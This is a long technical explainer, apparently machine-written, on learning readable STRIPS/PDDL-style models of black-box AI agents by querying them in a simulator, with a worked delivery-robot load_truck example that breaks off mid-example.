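# Learning readable models of black-box agents by querying them in a simulator

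## What it means to assess an agent by querying its simulator

Query-based assessment finds out what an AI agent can do, and under which conditions, without looking inside it. An agent here is any system that accepts instructions and acts on them, such as a delivery robot, a household robot, or a program that plays a video game. A second program, the assessor, gives the agent sequences of instructions to carry out in a simulator, records what happens, and builds a model from the results. For each instruction, the model lists what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards, in terms that the agent's user understands.

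People who use robots mostly did not build them, so they need another way to find out what the robots can do. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) describes someone who wants a robot to deliver groceries but does not know whether it is up to the job. The customer could ask a human courier whether they would pick up orders for several people, or whether it is all right to carry refrigerated food in an ordinary bag. A robot usually can't be questioned this way. Its software may be secret or too complicated to help, and may have drifted from its original specification because the robot learns. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) describes an elderly couple whose household robot adapts to their home. They would need to work out what it can do, what effects their commands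 would have, and when. In AIhub's *Interview with Pulkit Verma* (2024), Verma says that manufacturers often hesitate to share the internal workings of their systems, so he wants a third party to be able to assess them from outside.

### The parts and who supplies them

| Part | What it is | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The system under assessment | Its developer |
| Instruction set | The name of each instruction and the objects it takes | The developer, along with the agent |
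| Simulator | A software world in which the agent can act | The developer, who usually has one already |
| Vocabulary | The true-or-false concepts in which the user wants to read the result | The user |
| Assessor | The program that poses queries and builds the model | A third party |
| Model | The conditions and results of each instruction | The assessor, which returns it to the user |

To make a query, the assessor picks a starting state and a sequence of instructions, sets the simulator to that state, and gives the agent the sequence. The agent carries out as many of the steps as it can. The assessor records how many steps the agent completed and the final state of the simulated world, compares these with what various candidate models predict, and discards the candidates that got it wrong. There are far too many candidates to try one by one, so the procedure for choosing the next query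 is mainly what makes this practical.

Most agents cannot answer a direct question such as whether loading a truck requires the truck to be present. A robot that runs on a trained neural network, for example, has a rule that maps situations to movements, but no list of preconditions for an assessor to look up. Verma and colleagues make this point about simulator-based agents in general, and it explains why their assessor relies on execution. The agent also doesn't have to support the user's vocabulary or the language of the model. It only has to take instructions and act, as it already does.

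Srivastava (2021), in *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI*, argues that these demands are natural because developers already test their systems in simulators and a system that takes no instructions is useless. Verma's doctoral dissertation, *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (2024), lists four aims: a description that the user can understand, a correct description, a method that carries over to different types of system, and minimal requirements. It includes the last because manufacturers might otherwise refuse to support outside assessment at all. Simulator access lets the developer keep the software private while an outsider examines the behaviour. However, the resulting model describes the agent's behaviour in the simulator, so it will also reflect any bugs in the simulator.

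Many earlier methods infer an agent's rules by watching it at work, but they can mistake a coincidence in the recordings for a rule. *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a tutorial that Srivastava and Verma prepared for the AAAI conference in 2025, gives an example in which every package in the recordings happens to be brown. A learner that looks for what the successful cases have in common may conclude that the robot can only unload brown packages. More recordings from the same warehouse will not help. An assessor that can set up its own situations can put a white package in the truck and see what happens.

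### States, predicates and actions

The model is written in a notation from automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal.

A predicate is a true-or-false concept about objects. For example, with a package p1, a truck t1 and a location l1, the predicate "at" gives statements such as at(p1, l1), "package p1 is at location l1", and the predicate "in" gives in(p1, t1), "package p1 is in truck t1". A state specifies whether every such statement is true or false at one moment. By a convention called the closed-world assumption, a written state lists only the true statements, and any statement not listed counts as false.

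The simulator usually represents states in much more detail than the user's vocabulary does. Verma and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that the simulator state for a café server robot may consist of numbers such as roll, pitch and yaw, while the user's vocabulary has only statements like "the robot is at the red table". Each predicate therefore comes with a test that the assessor can run on the simulator's state. The test for at(p1, l1) might check whether the package's coordinates fall inside the loading bay. Many different simulator states then count as the same state in the user's vocabulary, which makes the description more readable but loses some detail.

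An action is a type of instruction that the agent can carry out. Its description has a header (the name and the parameters, which are placeholders for objects), a precondition and an effect. The precondition is the set of statements that must hold in a state before the agent can carry out the action. The effect is the set of statements that become true or false as a result. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, put this formally. Write pre(a) and eff(a) for the precondition and effect of an action a. Then:

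- a is applicable in a state s if s satisfies pre(a);
- carrying out a in s gives a new state a(s), in which eff(a) holds and every statement that eff(a) does not mention keeps the value it had in s.

Without the last clause, anyone describing how one package is loaded would also have to state that every other package, truck and building stays where it was.

Researchers write such descriptions in one of two closely related forms, STRIPS or PDDL. STRIPS was a problem-solving program that Fikes and Nilsson introduced in 1971, and its name now refers to the way it described actions: a precondition, a list of statements that the action adds, and a list of those it deletes. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998, gives planners a common file format for the same kind of content, along with various extensions. The assessment papers mostly call their models "STRIPS-like"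 and write them in PDDL or something close to it.

The example that runs through the rest of this account comes from Logistics, a standard test problem of the International Planning Competition, and Verma and colleagues use it in their 2019 paper. A delivery robot accepts the instruction load_truck(package, truck, location). Its true model, which the assessor does not know at the start, is this:

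```
(:action load_truck
  :parameters (?p ?t ?l)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?l)
                     (at ?p ?l))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t)
               (not (at ?p ?l))))
```

The question marks indicate parameters. The robot can load the package if the truck and the package are both at the location. Afterwards, the package is in the truck and no longer at the location. The effect does not include the truck's location, so the truck stays where it was.

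Suppose the robot starts in a state where at(t1, l1) and at(p1, l1) are true, and the assessor tells it to load p1 into t1 at l1 twice in a row. The first loading succeeds. The second fails because its precondition requires at(p1, l1), which the first loading made false. The assessor therefore records one completed step out of two, and a final state in which t1 is at l1 and p1 is in t1. A candidate model that lacked the effect "the package is no longer at the location" would have predicted two completed steps, so this one query rules it out.

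The user can also learn from what the model leaves out. The description of load_truck doesn't mention packages already in the truck, so according to this model the robot can keep loading packages as long as any remain. That answers the customer's question about orders for several people, at least for loading. If the real robot had room for only two packages, this model would be wrong, and the user would need a concept such as "the truck is full" in the vocabulary to write a correct one. The refrigerated food is a harder case because an assessor with only "at" and "in" couldn't express anything about temperature, however many queries it posed.

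### Three conditions on the setting

The method works best when the setting is fully observable, deterministic and stationary. Verma (2024), in *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems*, describes the first version of the assessor as being for this combination.

A setting is fully observable if the assessor can read the whole relevant state. The simulated warehouse in the load_truck example qualifies as long as the simulator reports the position of every truck and package. The state can also be reported as an image. Verma and colleagues also tested their assessor on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a small maze, with an agent that returned only pictures of the board. Each picture showed the whole board, so they could write image classifiers to extract the predicates. If loading a truck also required an unlocked cargo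 door and the simulator did not report the lock, the warehouse would not be fully observable. The assessor would see load_truck succeed in one state and fail in another that looks the same.

Determinism means that the same action in the same state always has the same result. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) formalizes this as a function T that takes a state and an action and returns one next state. A deterministic agent can still fail often, as long as it fails in the same situations each time. Unlike the load_truck robot, the café robot of the 2023 paper is not deterministic. Its pick-item instruction requires the robot to have a free arm and a charged battery and to be at the same location as the item. When these conditions hold, the robot ends up holding the item with probability 0.7, loses its charge with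 probability 0.2, and changes nothing with probability 0.1. One trial shows only one of these outcomes, so an assessor that tried pick-item once and saw nothing happen could easily conclude that the instruction does nothing.

Stationarity means that the agent does not change during the assessment. A robot meets this condition if its software stays the same from the first query to the last. Nayyar and colleagues describe a planetary rover that does not meet it. The rover could collect a rock sample whenever its battery was at least half full, but after an update it needs a full battery. Mission planners who know the old rover, but not what the update changed, would plan for samples that the updated rover cannot collect. If the update came before the assessment, the assessor would just learn the new rule. If it came afterward, the user would be left with an accurate model of the old rover.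 An update during the assessment is worst, because the assessor would combine answers from before and after the change as if they described the same rover.

The conditions can be hard for an assessor to tell apart. In the cargo door example, the robot is deterministic, but its results look random to an assessor that cannot see the lock. If somebody had permanently locked the door midway through the assessment, the robot itself would have seemed to change.

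### How the model differs from a benchmark score

Developers usually report what an AI system can do as the share of test tasks it completed, perhaps with the time or resources it used. Srivastava puts systems that only optimise such performance measures at "Level 0" of assistive AI. Because a score averages over tasks, it can hide whether the system can do the particular task a user is about to give it.

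Suppose two robots each complete 80 out of 100 loading tasks. The first fails in exactly the 20 tasks where the package and the truck are in different places. The second fails about one time in five, for no reason anyone can identify. The owner of the first robot can avoid every failure by bringing the package to the truck, but the owner of the second has no known way to prevent failures. The first robot's score also depends on how many of the test's tasks start with the package and the truck in different places. If 50 of the 100 did, the score would drop to 50%, but the model of the robot would stay the same because the robot itself hadn't changed.

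Benchmark scores are still useful alongside a model of this kind. The model doesn't describe how fast the robot loads a truck, or how gently it handles eggs unless the vocabulary has a word for broken eggs. It also doesn't include how often the preconditions will hold in ordinary use, so the customer can't work out an expected success rate from the model alone. Benchmarks also work on agents that violate all three conditions above, since they need only tasks and a way to grade them.

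Formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program satisfies a property, gives conditions and guarantees instead of averages. But as Srivastava and Verma explain, it starts from the program, assumptions about its environment and a safety property, such as that a car's velocity must always stay between 0 and 20. The designer has these, but the elderly couple don't have the program and would struggle to specify a property for a robot they intend to use for whatever comes up. They need to find out, in their own terms, what their own robot does now, and perhaps again next year.

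### Where the approach comes from

Pulkit Verma, Shashank Rao Marpally and Siddharth Srivastava developed the method at Arizona State University. They first circulated *Asking the Right Questions* in 2019 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2021. They describe it as the first work to generate a query strategy for learning this kind of model from a black-box agent.

At the same conference, Srivastava gave the wider reason for wanting this. He proposes that an AI system must make it easy for its operators, the people who may give it instructions, to *learn* how to use it safely. This strengthens the uncontroversial principle that a system must make it easy for its operators to use it safely, which he objects takes no account of training. Industrial robots satisfy the weaker principle because only skilled engineers may change what they do and everyone else keeps to designated safe areas.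 And if something goes wrong, the maker of an unsafe system can always blame the operator's lack of training. The stronger principle puts the burden of training on the system, so a machine that only experts can master does badly, even if it is safe when they use it.

Srivastava considers the weaker principle enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, which does a limited job and needs almost no skill to operate. The stronger one is for systems that take on a wide range of tasks for large numbers of people who are not AI experts. For these systems, he cites the query-answering work as a sign that a very small interface, which accepts instructions and returns simulated results, may be enough to evaluate a system independently. That work comes from his own group, and in 2021 the result covered only fully observable, deterministic and stationary settings.

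The group's later papers go beyond that starting point. The 2021 paper on capabilities covers how to find behaviours larger than a single action, Nayyar and colleagues deal with agents that have changed since the last assessment, and the 2023 paper handles random outcomes such as those of the café robot. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) applies PDDL-style models to black-box systems used to make sequences of decisions, including foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots.

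## Preparing the vocabulary, the simulator and the questions

Before its first query, the assessor needs the names of the agent's instructions, the user's vocabulary, a simulator that it can set to a chosen state, and a pool of states to start from. A mistake in any of these can end up in the finished model and look like a fact about the agent.

### Instructions and vocabulary

The assessor combines the user's predicates with the parameters of each instruction, which come from the developer's list. Verma and colleagues give the example of load_truck, which has three parameters. The predicate "at" relates two things, so there are nine combinations. Some make sense, such as at(package, location), but most are nonsense, such as at(location, truck) and at(truck, truck). Their implementation skips the three that use the same parameter twice. If the vocabulary also specified that only packages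 and trucks can be at something, and only at locations, two would remain. The assessor has to find out whether each remaining combination belongs in the precondition and whether it belongs in the effect. A larger vocabulary therefore requires more queries, which is a reason to leave out concepts the user doesn't care about.

In the papers, the user also supplies the test for each predicate, but few users could write one. The elderly couple might want to know whether the robot will leave their medicine on the table. Someone who knows the simulator's data format has to turn "on the table" into a calculation on coordinates and decide whether a bottle that sticks out over the edge counts.

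To set up a query, the assessor has to turn a short list of statements into one of the many simulator states that fit it. Marpally (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Action Models of Simulated Agents Through Agent Interrogation*, encountered this ambiguity in a version of the video game Zelda, where the player can only hit a monster it is facing but the vocabulary had no word for which way the player faces. Marpally assumed that the agent can get from any simulator state to any other with the same description. This is reasonable for a player who can turn around, but it would not be if the missing detail were something the agent can't change, such as whether the monster is asleep.

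### Reading predicates from images

Verma and colleagues' tests with pictures used two games, Sokoban and Doors, from PDDLGym, a set of simulated environments built from standard planning problems. In Doors, a player collects keys to get through locked rooms. PDDLGym includes the true PDDL model of each environment, which makes it easy to check what the assessor has learned.

The image classifiers were hand-written rules. As Marpally describes them, the program first finds the outlines in the picture and keeps the ones that form cells of the grid. It compares each cell with a stock image of every object, or sometimes just compares the colours, and picks the closest match. It then records the corresponding statement as true, such as at-player(cell_1_0) if cell_1_0 looks like the player, or clear(cell_1_0) if it looks empty.

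The assessor learned the correct model of both games this way, but these images are very easy to read because every object always looks the same and sits inside one cell. Marpally also gave the assessor a few predicates in advance, because PDDLGym uses them only to process and draw the state.

He assumes that the classifiers never make a mistake, and Verma and colleagues leave noisy classifiers to future work. Suppose a classifier can't detect packages inside trucks. After each load_truck action, the package would be gone from the loading bay and appear nowhere else. The assessor would conclude that load_truck makes packages disappear, and every further query would support that conclusion.

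An occasional error could be worse, even if the classifier gets 199 out of 200 pictures right, because a single misread picture can make the assessor discard the correct model. Repeating the query won't help, at least in the 2021 implementation, which stores each answer and reuses it.

### A simulator that can start from a chosen state

Marpally lists what the simulator has to provide: a supply of random valid states, a way to set a chosen state and run a sequence of instructions from it, and a check that the chosen state is valid. The check is needed because many combinations of true and false statements describe impossible states. In Sokoban, a cell can't be clear and contain a wall, and a block can't be marked as at the goal while its position is somewhere else. A state that leaves out the player's position is also invalid, because the player has to be in some cell.

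His program for running a query sets the starting state and then carries out the instructions one at a time. If an instruction leaves the state unchanged, the program counts that step as failed and stops. This rule makes sense for Sokoban, where a player who walks into a wall stays put. But if the delivery robot had an instruction to sound its horn, and the vocabulary had no word for noise, the assessor would conclude that the robot can never sound its horn.

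The program reports zero completed steps both when the simulator rejects the starting state and when the first instruction fails. Marpally warns that the assessor may learn false preconditions when it mistakes an invalid state for a failed action. For example, suppose a robot can open a gate by radio from anywhere, and the assessor has seen this work while the robot was at the gate. To test whether the robot needs to be there, the assessor deletes the statement "the robot is at the gate" and tries again. The state now gives the robot no location, so the simulator rejects it, and the assessor wrongly infers that the robot has to be at the gate. To avoid this, the assessor would have to find a valid state with the robot somewhere else and try the instruction there. Marpally notes that searching all the simulator's states for one takes a lot of computation.

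An agent with a reliable simulator of its own may not need an external one. The assessor could ask the agent what it thinks would happen, and Verma and colleagues point out that the resulting model would then reflect the agent's self-assessment. This approach depends heavily on the agent answering truthfully, an assumption Verma and Srivastava state in *Learning Generalized Models by Interrogating Black-Box Autonomous Agents*. With an external simulator, the assessor sees for itself what the agent did, although errors in the simulator's programming can still mislead the assessor.

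### The pool of starting states

The assessor also needs a set of starting states for its queries. Verma and colleagues collected theirs by random walks, in which the agent carries out random instructions in the simulator and the assessor saves states along the way. They used at most 60 states per domain in the 2021 experiments. For Sokoban and Doors, Marpally describes filling each cell of the grid with a random object and keeping the result if it is valid. He used 20 such states for each game.

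A random walk from a valid state produces only valid states, since the simulator generates them. The pool of saved states can be small because a query's instructions can take the agent to states outside it. For example, if no saved state has a package in a truck, a query can begin by loading a package into one.

Random walks are an easy way to fill the pool, but they can't vary anything the agent can't change. The delivery robot has no instruction for painting packages, so a random walk in the warehouse with only brown packages will never produce a white one. The assessor can then find out whether colour matters only if it can edit a saved state and the simulator accepts the result.

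### Two ways to ask about a plan

The queries described so far are *plan outcome queries*. In the papers' notation, the starting state is s_I, the sequence of instructions is a plan π, and the answer is a pair ⟨ℓ, s_ℓ⟩: the number of completed steps and the state at that point. Here is the double loading from the previous section in this form:

- s_I = {at(t1, l1), at(p1, l1)}
- π = load_truck(p1, t1, l1), load_truck(p1, t1, l1)
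- answer = ⟨1, {at(t1, l1), in(p1, t1)}⟩

The effect of loading is clear from this. The reason for the second failure is less clear, because two statements changed between the first attempt and the second. Loading may require the package to be at the location, or it may require that the package not already be in the truck.

The assessor can test this with another query. It puts the package at a different location, l2, leaves the truck at l1, and asks the robot to load the package once at l1. This fails even though the package is not in the truck, so the package does have to be at the location. To find out whether the robot *also* requires the package to be outside the truck, the assessor would need a state where the package is both at l1 and in the truck, which the simulator may well reject. If it does, the question has no practical importance, since models with and without the extra condition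 make the same predictions in every state that can occur.

Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, compare this with a more direct question, the *action precondition query*. It also consists of a starting state and a plan, but the answer is ⟨ℓ, p_F⟩, where p_F is the set of preconditions of the instruction that failed. For the double loading, the answer would be ⟨1, {at(t1, l1), at(p1, l1)}⟩, which gives the complete precondition of load_truck from a single query.

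When Verma and Srivastava put an answer into words, the agent names only one unsatisfied precondition, but their formal definition makes the answer the whole set. If the agent named only the unmet condition in this example, the assessor would not learn about the truck. To cover plans that succeed, they add a dummy instruction at the end that can never be carried out, so a failure at the dummy means the real plan worked. The formal answer also omits the final state, which the assessor needs in order to learn effects, although their example in words includes it.

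### What each question costs

Action precondition queries require very little work from the assessor. Verma and Srivastava calculate that it needs two queries per instruction: one where the instruction fails, which gives the precondition, and one where it succeeds, which gives the effect. The Logistics domain has six instructions, so 12 queries would be enough if the assessor already knew a state in which each instruction fails. With plan outcome queries, the number of queries can grow with the number of instructions times the number of predicate combinations, and the assessor has to work out what each answer implies. In their experiments, Logistics took 68 plan outcome queries.

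For the agent, though, plan outcome queries take less work to answer than action precondition queries. To answer a plan outcome query, it carries out no more instructions than the plan contains. To answer an action precondition query, an agent with no list of its own preconditions would have to try the instruction in every possible state, as Verma and Srivastava point out. Even a small warehouse with 3 trucks, 10 packages and 5 locations has about 130 billion states, if each truck is at one location and each package is either at a location or in a truck.

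They also compare the two types using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the required time or memory grows. For this they treat the agent as a database in which each row records a state, an instruction, the resulting state, and whether the instruction succeeded. A query becomes a logical formula that a program evaluates on this table. They then apply three measures from Vardi's work on database queries:

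- *Data complexity* is how the difficulty grows when the question stays the same and the table gets bigger, as when the assessor puts the same two-step plan to robots in larger and larger warehouses.
- *Expression complexity* is how it grows when the table stays the same and the question gets longer, as with longer plans for one robot.
- *Combined complexity* lets both grow.

| Query, and how it is written | Data | Expression | Combined |
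|---|---|---|---|
| Plan outcome, new variables for every step | AC⁰ | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Plan outcome, six variables reused | AC⁰ | ALOGTIME | PTIME |
| Action precondition, two variables | AC⁰ | ALOGTIME | PTIME |

AC⁰ and ALOGTIME contain problems that a computer with enough parallel hardware can solve almost immediately. Problems in PTIME can be solved in time that grows no faster than some power of the input size. PSPACE puts this limit only on memory, so the time may grow exponentially.

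The plan outcome query appears twice because its entry depends on how the formula is written. The obvious version has separate variables for the state after each step, so a longer plan needs more of them. The better version has variables for only the current state and the next one, and reuses them at each step. All the entries are upper limits, and a more compact formula might lower them.

The formula for action precondition queries seems to contain a slip. Taken literally, it counts a statement as a precondition if the instruction succeeds in *every* state where the statement is true and fails in every state where it is false. This works for an instruction with one precondition, but load_truck has two. Because load_truck fails when the package is at the location and the truck is not, the formula would not return at(p1, l1). Keeping only the condition about failure would fix this, and the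 shorter formula would still belong to the same classes.

The two types of query look equally hard for the agent because the results assume, as Verma and Srivastava acknowledge, that the agent has stored all its possible transitions in a table. In practice the difficulty differs, because simulator agents almost never have such a table. Without one, an agent has to generate the transitions before it can search them, and only the action precondition query requires all of them. Verma and Srivastava therefore implemented the assessor with plan outcome queries.

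Other kinds of question suit other agents. Srivastava and Verma describe the state reachability query, in which the agent says yes or no when asked whether it can get from one state to another. The agent must find the route itself, so it has to be able to plan. Agents whose actions have random outcomes need policy simulation queries, which this report covers later.

### Can this agent be assessed?

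More engineering can often fix a "no" to one of these questions:

1. Is there a complete list of instructions with their parameters? A game that responds only to arrow keys has no instruction like "get the key", so the assessor would first have to discover such actions for itself.
2. Does every predicate have a test that works? Try the tests on a few dozen states where a person can see the right answer, including awkward ones such as a package half inside the loading bay.
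3. Can the assessor set the simulator to a chosen state? Set one, read it back through the predicate tests, and compare.
4. Can the assessor distinguish a rejected state, a failed instruction, and an instruction that succeeded without changing anything in the vocabulary?

A "no" to one of the following means that the basic method does not fit the agent:

5. Does the simulated world stay still until the agent acts? A game with monsters that move on their own does not qualify.
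6. Does the same query always get the same answer? Turn off the store of earlier answers before trying this. If the answers differ, the outcomes may be random, or they may depend on something that the predicates don't capture.
7. Is each precondition a plain list of things that must all be true or false? Verma and colleagues assume this. A robot that can load a truck with either a forklift or a crane breaks the rule, unless the user adds a predicate such as "lifting equipment is available".
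8. Will the agent stay the same until the assessment is over? If nobody can promise this, repeat some of the first queries at the end. A different answer shows that something has changed, although identical answers don't prove that nothing has.

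## Choosing queries and eliminating wrong models

Once the instructions, vocabulary, simulator and starting states are set, the assessor has to decide what to ask. It can't check every possible model against the agent, because there are too many, even for a very small agent.

### How many models there are

An action's precondition can require a predicate to be true, require it to be false, or not mention it. The action's effect can make the predicate true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Of these nine combinations, Verma and colleagues exclude the two in which the effect would change nothing because the precondition already requires the value it sets. Seven combinations remain for each pair of a predicate and an action.

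Each additional pair multiplies the number of possible models by seven. An agent with 2 actions and 5 propositions (statements with the objects already filled in, like at(p1, l1)) has 10 pairs, so 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, models could describe it. Checking one per second would take almost nine years.

Some accounts give larger numbers because they keep the two redundant combinations. In their tutorial, Srivastava and Verma count 9⁴ = 6,561 models for a single open-door action with four predicates; leaving out the redundant combinations gives 7⁴ = 2,401. Both counts grow exponentially. Verma and Srivastava (2024) point out in *User-Aligned Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems* that the growth is even faster for agents whose actions have random outcomes.

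### Building the model one slot at a time

The Agent Interrogation Algorithm, which Verma and colleagues introduced with their first assessor, starts with an empty model and adds one detail at a time, rather than listing complete models and crossing them off.

Each detail fills a slot, which is one predicate in one place (precondition or effect) of one action. The papers call a slot a "pal tuple", for predicate, action and location. One slot covers whether load_truck requires the truck to be at the location, and another covers whether load_truck changes the truck's location. The agent with 280 million possible models has only 20 slots.

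The algorithm works like this:

1. Start with the empty model, in which every slot is undecided.
2. Pick an undecided slot.
3. Make three versions of the current model, with the slot set to true, false or absent.
4. Take two of the versions and find a distinguishing query, which is a query to which they predict different answers.
5. Give the query to the agent and record its answer.
6. Discard the version whose prediction the answer contradicts.
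7. Do the same for the other pairs of versions, then go on to the next slot, until none is left.

If a slot in the precondition is absent, the action works under that model whether the predicate is true or false. This differs from an undecided slot, where the model doesn't yet specify whether or how the action depends on the predicate. A model is abstract if it has at least one undecided slot and concrete if it has none.

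An abstract model can predict only part of the agent's answer. One that covers only the truck's location can't predict where the package will end up, so the assessor shouldn't reject it for leaving the package out. Verma and colleagues therefore count a model's prediction as consistent with the agent's answer if the agent completed the whole plan, the model predicted that it would, and everything in the model's predicted final state is also in the agent's final state. For this comparison, states have to list false statements as well as true ones. Otherwise, a version with no effects would pass even if the agent had just put the package in the truck.

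Verma and colleagues explained at the AAAI conference that at least one of the three versions always agrees with the agent, so the assessor never discards all of them. Sometimes two versions make the same prediction for every permitted query. They are then functionally equivalent, so the assessor keeps both and fills in the next slot in each.

Each slot has only three pairs of versions to compare, so the number of comparisons grows linearly with the number of slots as long as few equivalent versions accumulate. The share of slots settled gives the user a rough idea of how far the assessment has progressed.

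### Why one rejection removes many models

Suppose the assessor rejects the version in which load_truck requires the truck to be *away from* the location. It doesn't need to know anything about the package. Every concrete model with the same requirement is wrong too, because adding details can't correct one that is already wrong. Verma and colleagues prove this for abstract models in general.

With three predicates, load_truck has 7³ = 343 possible models. In 98 of them, the truck must be away from the location, because the effect on the truck's location can then take two values and each of the other two predicates has seven combinations (2 × 7 × 7). Rejecting that precondition removes all 98 models. For the agent with 280 million models, rejecting one setting of one precondition slot removes about 81 million.

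Verma and colleagues arrange the abstract models in a lattice, a diagram in which each point stands for a set of slots that the assessor has considered. The empty model is at the top. Each line downwards adds one slot, and the concrete models are at the bottom. If the assessor rejects a model at one level, it also rejects the three models that extend it at the next level, the nine at the level after that, and so on. (A few of these are among the redundant combinations, so the true numbers are slightly lower.)

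The lattice for load_truck has 64 points, one for every subset of the six slots. The assessor follows a single path from top to bottom and creates the models at each point when it gets there, so it never builds the whole lattice. According to Verma and colleagues, any order of slots leads to a correct result, although Marpally adds that preconditions must come before effects. This requirement comes from how the assessor finds its queries.

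### How a planner finds a distinguishing query

To distinguish two versions, the assessor needs a starting state and a sequence of instructions for which the versions predict different results. Verma and colleagues turn the search for this sequence into a planning problem so that they can use existing planning software. This software, called a planner, takes a starting state, a set of actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

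The assessor builds an artificial world that contains two copies of every statement, one for each of the two versions, i and j. For example, there are two statements about whether the truck is at l1, and they start with the same value. Each action updates both copies at once, as if the two versions were running side by side, and the planner's goal is to make the versions diverge.

The precondition of each action a in the combined world is

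    pre(a) = preᵢ(a) ∨ preⱼ(a)

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the planner can use an action if at least one version allows it. If it could only use actions that both versions allow, it would never find a difference between their preconditions.

The effect has two conditional parts, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

    when preᵢ(a) ∧ preⱼ(a):
        effᵢ(a) ∧ effⱼ(a)

    when (preᵢ(a) ∧ ¬preⱼ(a)) ∨ (¬preᵢ(a) ∧ preⱼ(a)):
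        p_ψ

If both versions allow the action, it changes each version's copy as that version predicts. If only one allows it, the action makes a special statement called p_ψ true. This statement records the disagreement and does not describe anything in the warehouse.

The goal is

    ∃p: (pᵢ ∧ ¬pⱼ) ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ pⱼ) ∨ p_ψ

The planner succeeds if some statement p is true in one copy and false in the other, or if only one version could carry out the last action.

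Two versions of load_truck might both require the truck to be at the location, while only one also requires the package to be there. If the truck starts at l1 and the package is somewhere else, only the version without the package requirement allows the robot to load. The planner then needs just one load_truck instruction to make p_ψ true. If the versions have the same precondition but differ on whether the package leaves the location, the planner needs an initial state where loading works. The two copies then differ in at(p1, l1) after one instruction.

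The plan may begin with preparatory steps whose effects the assessor has already learned, such as driving the truck to the package. It always ends with the action whose slot the assessor is testing. The two versions differ only in that slot, so both go through the same states until the final action.

The assessor tries the saved starting states one by one until the planner finds a plan. The planner works only with the candidate models, so the agent isn't involved at this stage. Verma and colleagues used the Fast Downward planner and got similar results with another planner, FF. They report that the longest plans had three steps.

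### Effects the assessor has not learned yet

Abstract models can also be wrong about what happens before the last action. Marpally gives an example from Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks on a table. The assessor wants to know whether the pickup instruction requires a block to be on the table. One version of the model requires this, and the other requires the block not to be on the table. The assessor starts the query with block B off the table and tells the robot to put it down and then pick it up.

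The assessor hasn't yet learned that putting a block down leaves it on the table, so in both versions B is still off the table after the first step. The version that requires B to be on the table therefore predicts that the robot will fail at the second step, and the other predicts that it will succeed. The robot completes both steps, so the assessor discards the version that requires B to be on the table, even though that version is correct.

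To prevent this, the assessor adds a temporary predicate called p_u, for "unknown", while it looks for a query. Suppose it is testing a slot for some predicate p:

- If another action's precondition slot for p is undecided, that action requires p_u to be true.
- If an action's effect slot for p is undecided, the action makes p_u true.
- If an action's effect slot for p is settled, the action makes p_u false.
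- If the slot under test is a precondition, the versions accept p_u as a substitute for whatever they require of p.

In the Blocksworld example, the assessor hasn't determined whether a block must be on the table or off it before the robot can put it down. The put-down action therefore requires p_u to be true. Because p_u is false at the start, neither version allows the first step, and the planner has to look for another query. If the assessor had determined the precondition but not the effect, putting the block down would make p_u true. Both versions would then allow the robot to pick the block up, and the plan would no longer distinguish them.

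This is why preconditions come first. If the assessor started with an effect slot of an empty model, every action would require p_u, so the planner could not carry out any action, let alone find one with different effects.

### When the agent cannot finish the plan

A completed plan can show that a condition is unnecessary. If the robot loads a package while some statement is false, load_truck doesn't require that statement to be true. But to show that a condition is necessary, the assessor has to see the robot fail, and a failure can have more than one explanation.

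Verma and colleagues describe two versions of load_truck that require only the truck to be at the location. In one, loading puts the package in the truck, and in the other it does nothing. The assessor starts with the truck at l1 and tells the robot to load the package. The robot can't, because the package isn't at l1. Both versions predicted that the robot could carry out the action, so the failure doesn't favor either one. Neither version yet includes the condition that the package must also be at the location.

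The assessor then sets the original comparison aside and investigates the failed action. It searches the saved states for one where the action works and where everything that was true when the action failed is also true, along with some other statements. Because the action works in that state, the assessor can already eliminate any option that requires a statement to be true when it is false there, or false when it is true there.

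To settle the rest, the assessor changes one statement at a time and has the agent try the action again. If making a true statement false stops the action from working, the precondition requires that statement to be true. If making a false statement true stops the action from working, the precondition requires that statement to be false. If the action still works, the statement isn't part of the precondition. The assessor can then remove these slots from its list.

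The published description of this step seems to contain a mistake. In both Verma et al. and Marpally, the assessor starts from the state where the action failed and adds statements from the working state. If the action still fails, the assessor adds that statement to the precondition as one that must be false. Suppose neither the truck nor the package is at l1 in the failed state. If the assessor adds only the truck, the action still fails because the package is missing. The assessor would then wrongly conclude that the truck must not be at l1, even though it is there in the working state. Starting from the working state instead avoids this error.

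### The load_truck example in full

At the start, the assessor knows that load_truck takes a package, a truck and a location. The vocabulary is limited to three predicates to keep the example short: at(?t, ?l) for the truck, at(?p, ?l) for the package, and in(?p, ?t). Each can appear in the precondition and in the effect, so there are 6 slots and 343 candidate models.

All the queries use the single instruction load_truck(p1, t1, l1) with different starting states. The simulator in this example accepts any combination of statements, as do the symbolic agents in Verma and colleagues' experiments, which run directly on a planning model.

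In the first query, the assessor tests the precondition slot for the truck's location. It compares a version that requires the truck to be at the location with one that requires it to be elsewhere. The truck starts at l1 and the package at l2. Only the first version predicts that the robot can load, but the robot completes zero steps.

The failure shows that 125 of the 343 concrete models are wrong, because they predict a successful loading from this state. But the algorithm records its progress slot by slot, and these 125 models don't share a single faulty setting that it could rule out. So it keeps all 343 models and begins to investigate the failure.

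**Query 2.** The assessor finds a saved state with both the truck and the package at l1. The robot completes the one step, leaving the truck at l1 with the package inside. Loading therefore doesn't require the truck or the package to be away from the location, or the package to be in the truck already. That leaves 125 models.

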